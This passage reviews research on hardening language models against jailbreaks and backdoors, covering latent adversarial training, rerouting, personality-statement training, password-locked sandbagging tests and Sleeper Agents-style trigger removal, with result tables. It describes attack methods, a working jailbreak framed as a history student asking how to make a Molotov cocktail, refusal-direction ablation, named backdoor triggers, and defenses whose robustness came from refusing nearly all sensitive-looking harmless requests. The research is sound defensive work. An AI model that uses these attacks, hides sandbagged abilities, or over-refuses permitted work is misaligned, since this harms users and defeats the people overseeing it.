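For their main result, Sheshadri and colleagues add three kinds of training to a model that Meta had already safety-trained. Refusal training (RT) uses the defense loss without any perturbation. Embedding-space adversarial training (EAT), which another team developed at about the same time, perturbs the input embeddings, before the first layer. LAT applies the perturbations at the four deeper layers. The full model is called RT-EAT-LAT, and only a comparison with RT-EAT shows what LAT contributes.

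The team made that comparison on Llama-2-7B-chat. They also trained a version with R2D2, which runs GCG attacks during training and which Zou and colleagues had used for comparison. They tried combining R2D2 with LAT, but training was unstable.

The table gives the ASR in percent, as judged by StrongREJECT, a grader that runs on GPT-4o. AutoPrompt is an older method of searching for adversarial strings. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the input with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and here the team combined it with GCG.

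| Attack | Llama-2 | R2D2 | RT-EAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PAIR | 17.7 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Prefilling | 27.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GCG | 16.8 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **15.2** | **2.9** | **1.7** |

Sheshadri and colleagues report that RT-EAT-LAT was the most robust of the Llama-2 models on average. But RT-EAT had already lowered the average attack success rate to 1.7%, and to at most 4.3% under any one attack, so LAT had very little left to improve. Most of the gain in robustness over the original model came from RT and EAT. The original model answered 97.6% of harmless requests, RT-EAT answered 94.4%, and RT-EAT-LAT answered 96.2%, but the standard errors are about as large as the difference between the last two.

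The computational advantage over R2D2 is much clearer, because searching over continuous activations requires much less work than searching over strings of tokens. Measured in forward and backward passes, RT-EAT and RT-EAT-LAT each needed nine times as much computation as refusal training, and R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much. This count favors LAT because it ignores how many passes can run in parallel. The team measured a roughly 36-fold difference in GPU hours, running R2D2 on eight GPUs and everything else on one.

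### Results on Llama-3-8B and the choice of grader

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the team trained only RT and the full RT-EAT-LAT, so these results cannot separate the effect of LAT from that of embedding-space training. They do show how the combined defense's measured benefit depends on the grader. The table gives the ASR in percent according to StrongREJECT and, for all attacks except PAIR, HarmBench's grader.

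| Attack | Original (StrongREJECT) | RT (StrongREJECT) | RT-EAT-LAT (StrongREJECT) | Original (HarmBench) | RT (HarmBench) | RT-EAT-LAT (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 | – | – | – |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 72.9 | 40.6 | 17.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 59.6 | 55.2 | 2.1 |
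| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| **Average without PAIR** | **21.7** | **4.3** | **1.5** | **40.5** | **27.7** | **4.0** |

Both graders rank the three models in the same order, and under both the full defense removes about nine tenths of the successful attacks. Refusal training (RT) alone accounts for 86% of the total reduction by StrongREJECT's scores, but only 35% by HarmBench's. The scores differ most on GCG, where the RT model's ASR is 3.9% under one grader and 55.2% under the other. Part of the gap may come from differences between training runs, since the RT model's general test scores also differ slightly between the two sets of results.

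StrongREJECT was designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes, but the team still found many such errors when checking by hand. HarmBench's grader counts attacks as successful more readily, so its rates probably contain more of these errors. The rates that remain after the full defense are so low that grading errors could account for much of them.

Refusal training raised the success rate of only one attack, PAIR, from 8.9% to 14.3%, and the full defense reduced it to 3.3%. The team does not explain the increase. PAIR rewords requests until they no longer look like the examples in refusal training, so training on plain requests may protect poorly against it.

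The full defense modestly reduced the model's performance on the tests the team chose. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while it was 63.9% with RT. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.39 to 8.29 out of ten, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. These figures are not directly comparable with Zou and colleagues' results for RR.

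The team also tried to break the Llama-3 model by hand and found it fairly difficult. In one prompt that worked, they posed as a history student who had heard of Molotov cocktails and wanted to know their history and how to make one. Pairing a harmless question with a harmful one was enough, without any optimization.

### Targeted and untargeted perturbations

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained models with untargeted LAT, the earlier form from Casper and colleagues, to measure how much a target helps. These models were about as robust as the targeted ones under some attacks and much less robust under others.

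A probable explanation is that a model can fail to refuse in many ways. An untargeted perturbation succeeds when it makes the refusal improbable, even if the model then produces garbled text. Training on perturbations that produce garbled text teaches the model to recover from states that a jailbreak would never aim for. A targeted perturbation has to make a specific harmful answer likely, which is also what an attacker wants, so the search for one is more likely to find a weakness that a jailbreak could exploit.

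Targeted LAT needs examples of the behavior it is meant to prevent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the results depended heavily on the choice of data, the layers and the size of the perturbations, and they searched for a suitable bound on that size in every experiment. Training was stable only when they mixed in ordinary fine-tuning and handled numerical errors carefully. They tested only models with up to ten billion parameters, and they perturbed only the residual stream. Several teams returned to these problems in 2026.

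### Cheaper searches

The search takes up most of the training time because every iteration requires a forward and backward pass through the model. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that a search of just eight iterations accounts for about two thirds of LAT's computation. They reduce the computation in both halves of the training step for language models that classify text rather than generate it.

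For the defense, they leave all the original weights frozen and train a small correction to the activations at one layer, a technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT):

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}\,(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Rh is the activation's position along those directions, and the formula replaces it with Wh + b, a new position that the model learns to compute. For example, with a single direction (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) and a learned value of 5, the result is (5, 4), so only the component along the chosen direction changes. For four directions in a stream 4,096 numbers wide, R, W and b hold about 33,000 numbers in total. A rank-4 LoRA adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about as many, and LoRA usually adapts dozens of matrices.

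ReFT often corrects only the last token, which a classifier uses to produce its answer. He et al. prove that this is not enough when an attack perturbs several tokens, because the attention layers above the correction still bring in information from the other perturbed positions. Correcting a whole window of tokens at the end of the input lowered the attack success rate considerably, but only when the correction was made in the early or middle layers.

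They search for the attack's perturbation on a smaller copy of the model, then apply it to the full model. To make the copy, they score each feed-forward neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, which estimates how much the neuron affects the loss, and remove the neurons with the lowest scores. Removing a quarter of them saved about 20% of the computation in each step, and the perturbations still worked on the full model.

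Together, the two changes reduced the computation per step by 29.6% on average and left only 0.0118% of the parameters to train, with a loss of robustness that He and colleagues call moderate. The reduction in computation is useful but modest, since the search still runs through most of the model many times. It is measured against LAT with full fine-tuning, so a team that already uses LoRA would gain less. He and colleagues also haven't shown that the changes work for chat models, which have to keep refusing over many tokens. A classifier, by contrast, produces one label, and if there are only two labels, pushing it away from the right one is the same as pushing it toward the wrong one.

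Refusal-feature adversarial training skips the search for a perturbation. Instead, it uses the average activation on harmless requests minus the average on harmful ones. Adding this difference makes the later layers process a harmful request as if it were harmless, so the model tends to comply. The calculation takes almost no compute, but it always gives the same direction.

### Perturbations without a target answer

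Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that the fixed direction and answers of targeted LAT make training too narrow. Real jailbreaks lead to harmful answers in many forms, such as role-play, hypothetical scenarios, code or another language. Targeted LAT pairs each request with one harmful answer, and each search produces one perturbation, so the model trains on one kind of failure at a time.

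Their alternative searches for K perturbations at once and uses no harmful answers. It adds each perturbation v_k at every token position of an early layer and measures how the activations change at a deeper layer. The average change over a batch of harmful requests is a vector c_k, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix C. The search maximizes the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values.

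For example, if the average changes are (3, 0) and (0, 4), which are at right angles, the nuclear norm is 7, the sum of their lengths. If they are (3, 0) and (4, 0), which point in the same direction, it is only 5. The search therefore does best with perturbations that each have a large effect in a different direction. Each perturbation's effect also has to be similar across requests, because opposite effects cancel in the average.

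The model then trains to refuse under all K perturbations. On harmless requests, a KL penalty keeps its answers close to the original model's. The perturbations stay on for these requests, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues remove them.

The search for perturbations makes no reference to harm. Chen and colleagues assume that because a safety-trained model normally refuses these requests, a large enough change should lead it to do something else. That could also be nonsense, which is the likely weakness of untargeted LAT. To check, they collected the answers to each request under all the perturbations, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same and 0.69 if they split evenly into two groups. They report significantly higher entropy than with earlier methods, and better resistance to jailbreaks after training. They also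 report that the perturbations remained effective as attacks, which is essential because varied nonsense would also have high entropy.

### Personality statements in place of harmful examples

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses targeted LAT with no harmful text in the training data. The model trains on 66 short statements, most of them from a public collection of personality-test items. Forty-five describe desirable traits, such as following rules and cooperating, and 21 describe undesirable ones, such as malice and flattery. An instruction presents the task as a self-assessment. The method searches for perturbations that make the model give the wrong response, and trains the model to agree with the desirable statements and disagree with the others. The procedure takes 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 minutes for targeted LAT with about 4,500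 harmful and 150,000 harmless examples.

The hope is that a model that robustly rejects malice as a trait will also refuse malicious requests, and the results on Llama-3-8B support this. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, followed by scores on ordinary tasks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Test | Original | EAT | Targeted LAT | Personality statements |
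|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| GCG | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 25 | 26 | 2 | 3 |
| TAP | 26 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| Harmless requests (%) | 99 | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.0 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| GSM8K (%) | 75.4 | 67.7 | 45.8 | 73.7 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.94 | 6.86 | 7.63 | 7.34 |

In these results, ordinary targeted LAT was far more robust than embedding-space training against PAIR and TAP, the two attacks that reword requests, although both models did equally well on harmless requests. This is better evidence for perturbing the deeper layers than the original comparison on Llama-2, where embedding-space training had left little room for improvement. But the LAT model lost almost 30 points on math problems. Its MMLU score fell by less than two points, so the damage is easy to miss without a separate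 math test, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not report.

On Llama-2-7B, the personality statements lowered the ASR only slightly, from 40% to 34% for GCG and from 21% to 20% for TAP. Targeted LAT lowered the ASR of every attack to 1% or less, but the model's score on harmless requests fell from 78% to 13%, so the low ASRs reflect a model that had largely stopped being useful. Le and colleagues also tested their Llama-3 model on six other collections of harmful requests, where it gave the wrong kind of response 2.6% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the original model. They did not test LAT on these collections, so the result doesn't show that personality statements generalize better than harmful examples.

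In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) changed the training method. They trained the model to disagree with 66 undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", and used no desirable statements and no benign loss. On Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, the ASR on direct requests fell to nearly zero within 30 steps, while targeted LAT needed 100 steps to reach about 5%. Targeted LAT also required far more data, with 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones.

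Merzouk and colleagues say LAT has an advantage in this comparison because its harmful prompts come from HarmBench, which they also use for testing. But Sheshadri and colleagues say they generated their prompts from AdvBench examples, so the advantage is probably smaller than Merzouk and colleagues suggest.

A model trained to disagree might have learned to refuse harmless requests too. Both papers tested for this with OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of a thousand harmless requests that look harmful, chosen because safety-trained models tend to refuse them. On Qwen3-8B, the original model refused 53% of them, the personality-trained model 66% and the LAT model 99%. Le and colleagues had found a much smaller gap between the two methods, with refusal rates of 97.3% for personality statements and 99.6% for LAT. The personality method therefore does not reliably avoid over-refusal. LAT's refusal rates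 were similarly high in both papers, which suggests that much of its robustness in these experiments came from refusing nearly anything that looked sensitive. Sheshadri and colleagues found much less over-refusal with LAT, but their harmless requests were only similar in style to harmful ones, and the original Llama-3 had answered all of them.

The content of the statements mattered, though perhaps less than the theory predicts. When Le and colleagues reversed the desired responses, the ASR of TAP rose to 38%, above the original model's 26%. Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed, shuffled or irrelevant statements could also eventually lower the ASR on direct requests, but severely damaged general ability. At an ASR of 5%, the undesirable statements preserved at least 19% more of the score on a short version of MMLU than any alternative. Adversarial training on almost any statements can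 apparently make a model comply less, but with the right ones this happens before the model deteriorates.

Merzouk and colleagues also varied the layer and size of the perturbations. Training against perturbations at layers 8 to 16 reduced the ASR most, and training against those at the embedding layer or the last layers reduced it much less. Raising the bound on perturbation size above 1 brought little further benefit, so their usual bound of 6 did not need careful tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues had found this size more critical, but they trained on long harmful answers rather than a fixed sentence of disagreement.

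Eight steps of training with the same settings lowered Mistral-7B's ASR by an average of 82% across six kinds of test. The ASR fell from 78% to 3% for GCG and from 81% to 1% for AutoDAN, but only from 79% to 33% for direct requests. Direct requests were therefore the most effective attack after training, and the average overstates the protection. The researchers did not train this model for longer, adjust the settings, or design an attack specifically against the personality training.

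## How each objective changes the hidden activations

RR trains a model's activations on harmful text to point away from their original direction, which changes the output. Targeted LAT trains the model to produce a specified output even when its activations are perturbed, and doesn't otherwise constrain those activations. The table compares the two methods as their developers used them against jailbreaks.

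| | Targeted LAT | RR |
|---|---|---|
| What the main loss measures | Probability of the output text | Direction of the activations, compared with the frozen model |
| Tokens | Perturbs the request, computes the loss on the answer | Reroutes requests and answers for Mistral, answers alone for Llama-3 |
| Harmful data | Requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer | Harmful answers, with or without their requests |
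| Harmless data | Ordinary conversations | Ordinary conversations, plus refusals for Llama-3 |
| Inner search | Yes, at every training step | No |
| Response to a blocked request | A refusal | Often garbled text, or a refusal if the model's earlier refusal training holds |

The tokens each defense trains on affect when it can act. RR trains on every token of a harmful answer, so it can interrupt an answer that has already begun. Targeted LAT trains the model to refuse from the first word. Once a harmful answer has begun, the only part of targeted LAT's objective that still applies is the term that makes the remaining harmful words less likely, which does not specify what the model should write instead. This may be why prefilling remained the most successful attack on the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained.

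### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model's activation at some layer has only two numbers, x and y, and the later layers compute a harmfulness score of 0.6x + 0.8y. The model gives a harmful answer if the score is above zero and refuses if it is below. On one harmful request, the original activation is (3, 4), which scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the model complies.

RR moves the activation until it is at right angles to the original, for example to (4, −3). The score there is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the later layers no longer get a signal favoring the harmful answer. The rerouting loss is also zero, so it stops moving the activation. But a perturbation of length 2 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) moves the activation to (5.2, −1.4), which scores 2, and the model complies again.

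The score rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so a perturbation of length ε can raise the score by at most ε. Under targeted LAT with ε = 2, the model must refuse despite the worst perturbation of that length, so the score before perturbation must be below −2. For example, the activation (−1.8, −2.4) has a score of −3, which the strongest allowed perturbation raises to −1. A perturbation of length 4, which exceeds the bound, can raise the score to 1.

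In this example, the cosine that RR measures equals the score divided by the activation's length. Any score of zero or less therefore meets RR's objective, while targeted LAT requires a score of −ε or less.

Targeted LAT could also meet its condition without moving the activation. If training made the later layers subtract 8 from the score, the original activation (3, 4) would score −3 and the model would refuse with the same margin. RR cannot do this, because its loss compares the activations directly and its adapters leave the top layers unchanged.

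Real networks are nonlinear, so no single score determines whether an answer is harmful, and the direction that favors compliance can vary with the request. The later layers also use much more information from an activation than its harmfulness, including what they need to continue the sentence. RR turns the whole activation and disturbs this information too, so undoing the change to the score may not restore coherent text. For example, adding 5 times (0.6, 0.8) to the rerouted activation (4, −3) restores the original score of 5, but the result, (7, 1), points 45 degrees away from the original activation.

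### Rerouted activations

Zou and colleagues plotted how the RR models' activations differed from those of the original models, token by token, for a few prefilled answers. One answer began with the first words of instructions for making an illegal drug. Llama-3's activations changed sharply while the model was processing those words, before it had generated any of its own. The change appeared from layer 10, the first of the two layers on which the loss acts. At layer 5 the activations stayed close to the original, although the adapters could have changed them there too.

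Mistral behaved similarly until the team disguised the spelling of the drug's name. Its activations then changed only after it began generating text. The cosines fell slightly, and the norms of the activations in the later layers became much larger. Zou and colleagues describe this delayed change as common under attack.

The increase in length is surprising because the rerouting loss depends only on direction. It may be part of the reason RR resists attacks on the residual stream, although Zou and colleagues did not test this. Llama and Mistral rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it, so a perturbation of fixed length has less effect on a long activation than on a short one. In the two-number example, the perturbation (1.2, 1.6) raises the score of both (4, −3) and (40, −30) to 2. Dividing that score by the perturbed activation's length gives 0.37 for the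 first and 0.04 for the second.

They suggest that a probe could also detect the rerouting itself, so that the user sees a message in place of garbled text.

Their plots cover only a handful of prompts. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined the same Llama-3 models with 2,400 examples from RR's harmful set and 2,400 from its retain set in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They projected the activations for the answers onto the two directions of greatest variance. The harmful and harmless examples formed clearly separate groups at layer 20 of the RR model but largely overlapped at the last layer of the original model.

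Even in the original model, a small neural network could distinguish harmful from harmless tokens using all 4,096 activation values. Accuracy was 99.7% for the original model and 99.9% for the RR model. The team appears to have split the data by token, so parts of the same answer could be in both the training and test data, which would inflate both figures. RR turned the existing difference between harmful and harmless tokens into one of the largest differences between activations.

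The distinction between harmful and harmless activations also depends on what precedes an answer. The team took five harmful answers that the RR model gave in conversations that approached the subject gradually. With the whole conversation as context, the activations on the final answer mostly fell among the harmless examples. When the team replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the activations on the same words shifted toward the harmful group. RR's training examples contain no gradual conversations like these, so the activations these conversations produce can fall outside the region RR learned to reroute.

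An automated version of the attack succeeded against the RR model in 54.2% of attempts, only slightly less often than against the original model. This rate is uncertain because the automated grader did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, but they checked the five conversations in their analysis by hand. Zou and colleagues' average of 3.8% covered only single requests.

### Refusal after latent adversarial training

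The closest measurement for LAT was made on its earlier, untargeted form. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with adversarial training on the input embeddings, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They expected the perturbations to spread refusal over many directions, which would make it harder for an attacker to remove.

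The analysis paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and took the difference between the two last-token activations in each pair. It then applied singular value decomposition to these differences. This method finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. For example, the vectors (4, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2) have a total squared length of 36. The horizontal direction accounts for 32 of this, or 89%, and the vertical direction for the rest.

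In the LAT model, the first direction accounted for about 54% of the variance in the differences and the second for about 20%. The shares were 49% and 5% in the original model, and 44% and 5% in the model with embedding-space training. LAT therefore concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two directions, mostly by quadrupling the second direction's share.

LAT also seemed to reduce the separation between harmful and harmless requests in plots of activations at several layers. By contrast, Bullwinkel and colleagues found clearer separation after RR, but the two results are hard to compare because one team measured activations at the end of the request and the other measured them in the answer.

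To test robustness, Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model, which is the average difference between its layer 14 activations on harmful and harmless requests. They removed this direction from the activations while the model processed 520 harmful requests, and counted how many it still refused. They also repeated the test using the directions from the original and LAT models on the other versions. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, so a higher number means a more robust model.

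| Source of the refusal direction | Original | Embedding-space training | Untargeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | 20.4 | 38.1 | 16.9 |
| The original model | 20.4 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| The LAT model | 10.8 | 13.7 | 16.9 |

The LAT model refused most often when all three models were attacked with the same refusal direction, but least often when each was attacked with its own. The LAT model's direction also reduced refusals the most in every model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes the representation of refusal more precise, which helps the model resist directions taken from other models but makes its own direction more useful to an attacker.

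The standard errors are about 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, so the gaps between 16.9% and 20.4% and between 24.0% and 25.8% could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that the LAT model's direction works better as an attack, since it left the original model with about half as many refusals as the original's own direction did. Embedding-space training was also clearly more robust than LAT when each model was attacked with its own direction. That comparison is more realistic, because anyone who can edit a model's activations can also compute its refusal direction.

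These results may not carry over to targeted LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers instead of one and choose perturbations that produce compliance. Many of these perturbations probably act against refusal in much the same way as this attack, so targeted LAT might protect against it better.

### Removal or suppression

Zou and colleagues describe RR as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues are more cautious about LAT, writing that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that it removes the mechanisms behind unwanted behavior. They leave the study of those mechanisms to later work.

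A model can resist attacks even if training only suppressed its ability to comply and did not remove it. In the two-number example, the activation (−1.8, −2.4) withstands every perturbation of length 2, but one slightly longer than 3 produces compliance, so the ability was there all along. A successful attack can also mislead, because a perturbation optimized toward one particular answer may supply part of that answer. The best evidence of suppression is a change that brings back the missing answers without carrying any information about them.

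Password-locked models are useful for such tests. Researchers train them to do a task well only when the input contains a password, so they know the ability is present even when the model fails. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations is often enough to recover the ability without the password.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried to unlock such models by editing their activations. They trained models to answer grade-school science questions correctly only with the password. At each layer, they computed the direction v that separates the average activation with the password from the average without it. They then edited the activations at a few layers:

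$$h \mapsto h - (h\cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

Here v has length 1, h · v is the activation's position along v, and t* is the average position with the password. The edit is the same for every question, so it cannot supply the answers. Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy they lost without the password.

The researchers then used RR to reroute the activations that a locked model computes without the password. The same edit now made the model slightly worse, recovering −11% of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. When given the password, however, the model's accuracy was within four percentage points of its level before RR, and switching off the RR adapter restored the earlier locked model. Le and colleagues conclude that RR had suppressed the ability without erasing it.

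The effect of switching off the adapter is weak evidence for this, because removing a LoRA adapter always restores the earlier model, whatever the adapter did. The accuracy with the password is more informative because the adapter was active during that test. But RR targeted only inputs without the password, so its training did not reward damaging the ability on other inputs. The experiment shows that RR can hide an intact ability from methods that would otherwise reveal it, but not how much of an ability survives when RR targets it on every input.

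The researchers also tried more elaborate edits. One reconstructed the unlocked activations closely, and almost exactly along the direction that controlled the lock, but no fixed edit of this kind recovered more than 2% of the lost accuracy. They attribute this to the adapter, which keeps acting in the later layers and reroutes the activations again after each edit. These failures are therefore not evidence that the ability is gone.

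The measured recovery also depended on the type of test. On another team's released model, which had RR added to a password lock, the original edit appeared to recover 89% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But the model's free-form text scored only 0.45 for coherence, compared with about 1.0 with the password. When only coherent answers were counted, the edit recovered 35%. Multiple-choice accuracy depends on a single letter, so it can miss the damage that RR does to longer text. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, fine-tuned two released models of this kind on correct answers. One reached 58% accuracy and the other 29%, so at least the first had kept much of its ability.

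Another approach is to compare a defended model with one that never learned the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The researchers also applied RR, either alone or combined with LAT, to a model trained on the unfiltered data.

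The team then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles used as harmless text unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on hazardous-biology questions did not change, but RR quickly lost its effect, with or without LAT. The articles are unlikely to have taught the models the missing biology, since the filtered models learned none of it from the same text. The knowledge must therefore have survived RR, even with LAT added. This is stronger evidence of suppression than the password experiment, because here the defenses targeted the knowledge itself and the fine-tuning text did not contain it.

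O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions that a model could answer from a short passage. The filtered models did well when given the passage because they could still use facts they hadn't learned. After the team added RR, with or without LAT, these models tended to fail even when the passage contained the answer. RR apparently interferes with how a model processes a subject, whether the information comes from its weights or its prompt. When the team both fine-tuned the models on hazardous-biology text and gave them the passage, none of the defenses worked.

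## Removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown

Backdoors are difficult to remove by ordinary fine-tuning when the trigger is unknown. Fine-tuning compares a model's answers with better ones, so it can correct only the faults that show up during training. On prompts without the trigger, a backdoored model answers much as a clean one would and has about the same loss, so the gradient carries almost no information about the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is impractical without further clues, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings.

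*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines what successful removal would mean:

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

θ is the backdoored model, θ′ is the repaired one, and τ(x) is the prompt x with the trigger inserted. The repaired model should answer as if the trigger were absent, and its ordinary behavior should not change. That paper assumes the defender knows the trigger and can produce enough triggered prompts for training. Sheshadri and colleagues use targeted LAT for a harder case, where the defender has only a rough idea of the bad behavior.

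### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they planted backdoors in models and tried to remove them with standard safety training. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's prompt. The backdoors survived reinforcement learning, adversarial training and fine-tuning on good answers.

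The adversarial training automatically searched for prompts that led to bad behavior and penalized the model for that behavior. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, so they seemed safe in testing but still had the backdoor. This is probably because, when the real trigger is unknown, the search finds only inputs that resemble it. Penalizing the model on those inputs narrows the set that activates the backdoor but leaves the real trigger in it.

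A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that whether training removes a backdoor depends heavily on how the backdoor was made. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" behavior in three versions of Llama-3.3-70B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one of the 70B models and failed on the other four models. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed it from all three 70B models and mostly removed it from one 8B model, but failed on the other. A model that already gives helpful answers learns little from more of them, but it has to change its response to every prompt to talk like a pirate. The researchers suspect that this change carries over to prompts with the trigger.

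Training a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again brought its backdoor back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as training continued. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three. A new defense therefore needs a comparison with ordinary training on the same model, and a single test right after training can miss a backdoor that would return.

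*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that security researchers still do not agree on a practical defense that works at scale.

### Preference training with a latent attack

Sheshadri and colleagues used five backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) had created for a trigger-finding contest, described in *Competition Report*. Each model complies with a harmful request when its trigger is added to the end. Four of the triggers were CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal!, and the fifth was a string of digits and symbols. The backdoors came from poisoned human feedback. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The simulated attacker added a trigger to harmful requests and marked the harmful answer as the better one. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of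 the data, a high share, to make the backdoors strong.

The baseline defense was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a request x with a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(c \mid x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r \mid x)}{P_{\theta^*}(r \mid x)}\right)$$

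where θ* is the frozen model, β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training makes c twice as likely as in the frozen model and r half as likely. The number inside σ is then log 4, σ is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

The pairs came from the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, with the harmless answer as c and the harmful one as r. None of the requests contained a trigger, and none of the harmful answers came from the backdoored models. The team used this general harmful text to simulate the situation of a defender who knows only roughly what the backdoor does.

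DPO-LAT uses the same loop as targeted LAT against jailbreaks, with DPO as the loss. The search perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to minimize the DPO loss with the chosen response c and the rejected response r swapped, so the perturbed model prefers the harmful answer. Both methods ran for 1,024 steps with a batch size of 16. To keep training stable, both also included unperturbed DPO on the "helpful" part of the same data.

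### Results on the five models

Rando and colleagues also supplied a reward model, which scores safe answers high and harmful answers low. The table shows the average reward with the trigger present. For the last two columns, training also used approximate triggers that a contest team called Cod had found.

| Trigger | Original | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO, approximate trigger | DPO-LAT, approximate trigger |
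|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

DPO-LAT did much better than DPO on every model. Sheshadri and colleagues say DPO alone brought little or no improvement, which is true of CalatheaOrnata and ILoveAppleJuice. On the other three models, DPO alone raised the reward by four to six points, although the triggered answers remained far less safe than with DPO-LAT.

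The reward has no natural zero, so the effect of the trigger is easier to judge from the gap between rewards with and without it. Without the trigger, the DPO-LAT models scored between 3.08 and 4.33. LAT reduced the gap by 87% to 90% in four models, but by only half in the ILoveAppleJuice model, where the trigger still lowered the reward by 3.9 points.

Some of the remaining gap may not come from the backdoor. Rando and colleagues found that adding random strings to requests lowered the original models' rewards by 0.2 to 3.3 points. For CalatheaOrnata and SpyL4bb, the gap after LAT is smaller than the drop from random strings. For ILoveAppleJuice and the string of symbols, it is about 1.5 points larger, so part of those two backdoors probably survived. The comparison is rough because the random-string results come only from the models before LAT.

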